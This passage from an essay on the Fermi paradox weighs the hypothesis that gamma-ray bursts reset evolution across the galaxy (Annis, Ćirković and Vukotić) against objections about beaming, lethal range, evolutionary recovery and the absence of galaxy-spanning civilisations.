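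Because a burst's radiation is beamed, it would reach on average only one planet in 50 even if its range were unlimited, so Q cannot be much more than 0.02. A burst at the galactic centre with its beams lying flat in the disc would reach more planets, but its beams would still sweep only about an eighth of the disc. With a more realistic lethal range of 5 kpc, even a bright burst near Earth would catch only about 0.2% of the galaxy's stars in its beams.

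The expected number of unscathed planets in a billion falls below one after five bursts if Q is 0.99, but after about a thousand if Q is 0.02. The resets would also come at different times on different planets, so they would not produce the synchronised history that Ćirković and Vukotić need.

Bursts have too short a lethal range for their frequency to make up for their narrow beams. A typical galaxy produces about one burst aimed at any given planet every 10 million years, which is close to the frequency at which separate setbacks could empty a galaxy. But most of those bursts happen too far away to do serious harm.

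The most worrying recent estimate comes from the record-bright burst of October 2022. Earlier researchers had calculated that a burst that bright should reach Earth only about once in 10,000 years, yet astronomers saw one within about 50 years of starting to look. Finke and Razzaque (2024), in *Is Gamma-ray Burst 221009A Really a Once-in-10,000 Year Event?*, suggest that it belonged to a separate population of bursts with very narrow jets. Bursts that bright could then come as often as once in 200 years, and this population would produce one strong enough to cause a mass extinction on Earth about every 500 million years. Confirming that the population exists would probably take more than a century of observation.

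If this population exists, bursts are more dangerous to each planet but even less able to strike many at once. In the model, each jet spreads only about 0.8 degrees from its axis, so a pair of jets would cover roughly a ten-thousandth of the sky. The jets must also come from relatively nearby galaxies, or astronomers would see more faint bursts than they do. Finke and Razzaque put the limit at a redshift of about 0.38, which corresponds to roughly the last 4 billion years. A population that appeared so recently would have made the galaxy more dangerous during Earth's lifetime, but Annis's argument requires the danger to have declined.

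Ćirković and Vukotić treat bursts as placeholders for any disaster that covers a large part of the galaxy and becomes rarer with time. They suggest other possible causes of galaxy-wide resets, including climate change as planetary systems cross the galaxy's spiral arms, and comets that the galaxy's gravity sends towards planets. But planetary systems cross the arms at different times, and each has its own comets, so it is hard to see how either could strike most planets at once. Ćirković and Vukotić have not identified a cause that certainly does.

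### Does a setback have to start evolution again?

Hanson pointed out that sea life would be sheltered even if a burst reached every planet. He also noticed the less obvious assumption that land animals take equally long to become intelligent however advanced sea life already is. After a burst, the land would be open to whatever had evolved in the sea. Fish with backbones, jaws and paired fins would start far ahead of the first animals. Later bursts would therefore set life on land back by less time than earlier ones, and some progress would accumulate across bursts.

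Itzhak Shechtman, an Israeli writer on extraterrestrial civilisations, raised a broader objection, reported in Centauri Dreams' *A Further Look at Galactic Catastrophism* (2006). Life on Earth has survived five major mass extinctions and 23 lesser ones in the last 570 million years. Even the worst, at the end of the Permian, killed 96% of marine species but did not return life to its beginnings. Shechtman also ran Annis's model with different values and found that the average time between bursts was 30 times as long as intelligence needs to evolve. In that case the galaxy would have passed through its phase transition long ago.

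One reply to Shechtman's first point is that any observers would find such a record of survival. A reader called Adam gave a better one in a comment below the article. He said that Annis never claimed bursts sterilise planets, and that killing the large land animals would be enough to delay intelligence. This is a fair reading of Annis, and it makes Earth's mass extinctions look like examples of his mechanism instead of evidence against it.

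It is less clear how long the delay would last. Ćirković and Vukotić argue that evolution depends so heavily on accidents that diverting it from a path towards intelligence would cause a huge delay. But if so few paths lead to intelligence, most planets might never find one even without bursts. That is close to Carter's conclusion, which they reject. If intelligence is instead a fairly likely result once large land animals exist, recovery should be quick, and a modest gap between bursts would be long enough. *On the "Galactic Habitable Zone"* takes this second view of supernovae, and estimates that 250 million years between lethal ones would probably be more than enough for land life to recover. Annis's present interval between bursts, 220 million years, is not much shorter.

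### A crowd of new civilisations

Even if all its premises held, the model would describe a delay more than a lasting filter. Almost every planet hit by a burst could still produce intelligence later, and when bursts become rare, intelligence appears in many places. In the 2008 simulation, about a tenth of the billion planets need between 100 and 200 million years to produce intelligence. If one burst reset them all and the next 200 million years were quiet, about 100 million planets would do so.

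Ćirković and Vukotić accept this consequence and draw predictions from it. Searches for alien signals should succeed in less time than it takes to settle the galaxy, and the civilisations they find should be close to ours in age. Simple life should be widespread. The dates of radiation damage on the Moon, which has little erosion, should match those of some mass extinctions on Earth. In a summary of their models, *Astrobiological Landscape and Neocatastrophism* (2009), they add that Earth is among the first planets to produce intelligence and that the number of such planets should rise suddenly within about a billion years.

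But "close in age" is a loose description. Two planets that start from the same reset could easily reach technology tens of millions of years apart, because the pace of evolution varies. On Earth, mammals lived alongside dinosaurs for about 100 million years before an impact ended the dinosaurs' dominance. Among millions of planets, the fastest should be far ahead of the average, and a lead of 100 million years would be enough to fill the galaxy. The sky would be silent now only if we were among the very earliest civilizations, or if those ahead of us were still on their way.

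Ćirković argues that it would not be a remarkable coincidence for us to live during the transition. Before it, no observers could evolve. After it, older civilisations will occupy the galaxy, and he thinks new ones will be as unlikely as an undiscovered Stone Age tribe in modern Europe. Observers who evolve independently should therefore expect to find themselves in the short period between. This argument explains why we would live during a transition if there is one, but it isn't evidence that there is one. In his 2009 review, Ćirković also allows that chance could have left pockets of planets that escaped the resets for much longer, and a civilisation from any of them could have arrived long before us.

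Other galaxies make the timing harder still to explain. In a second paper, whose abstract Hanson quotes, Annis looked for civilisations that use most of their galaxy's starlight and found none in 137 galaxies. Ćirković and Vukotić expect this, because bursts should have declined at roughly the same pace in similar galaxies. But a similar decline does not make random gaps between bursts fall at the same time. If bursts occurred at Annis's rates in each of those galaxies, nearly all of them should already have had a quiet interval of 200 million years, and many should have had their first such interval billions of years ago. The absence of such civilisations in Annis's search is therefore evidence against the model, unless civilisations hardly ever use energy on that scale.
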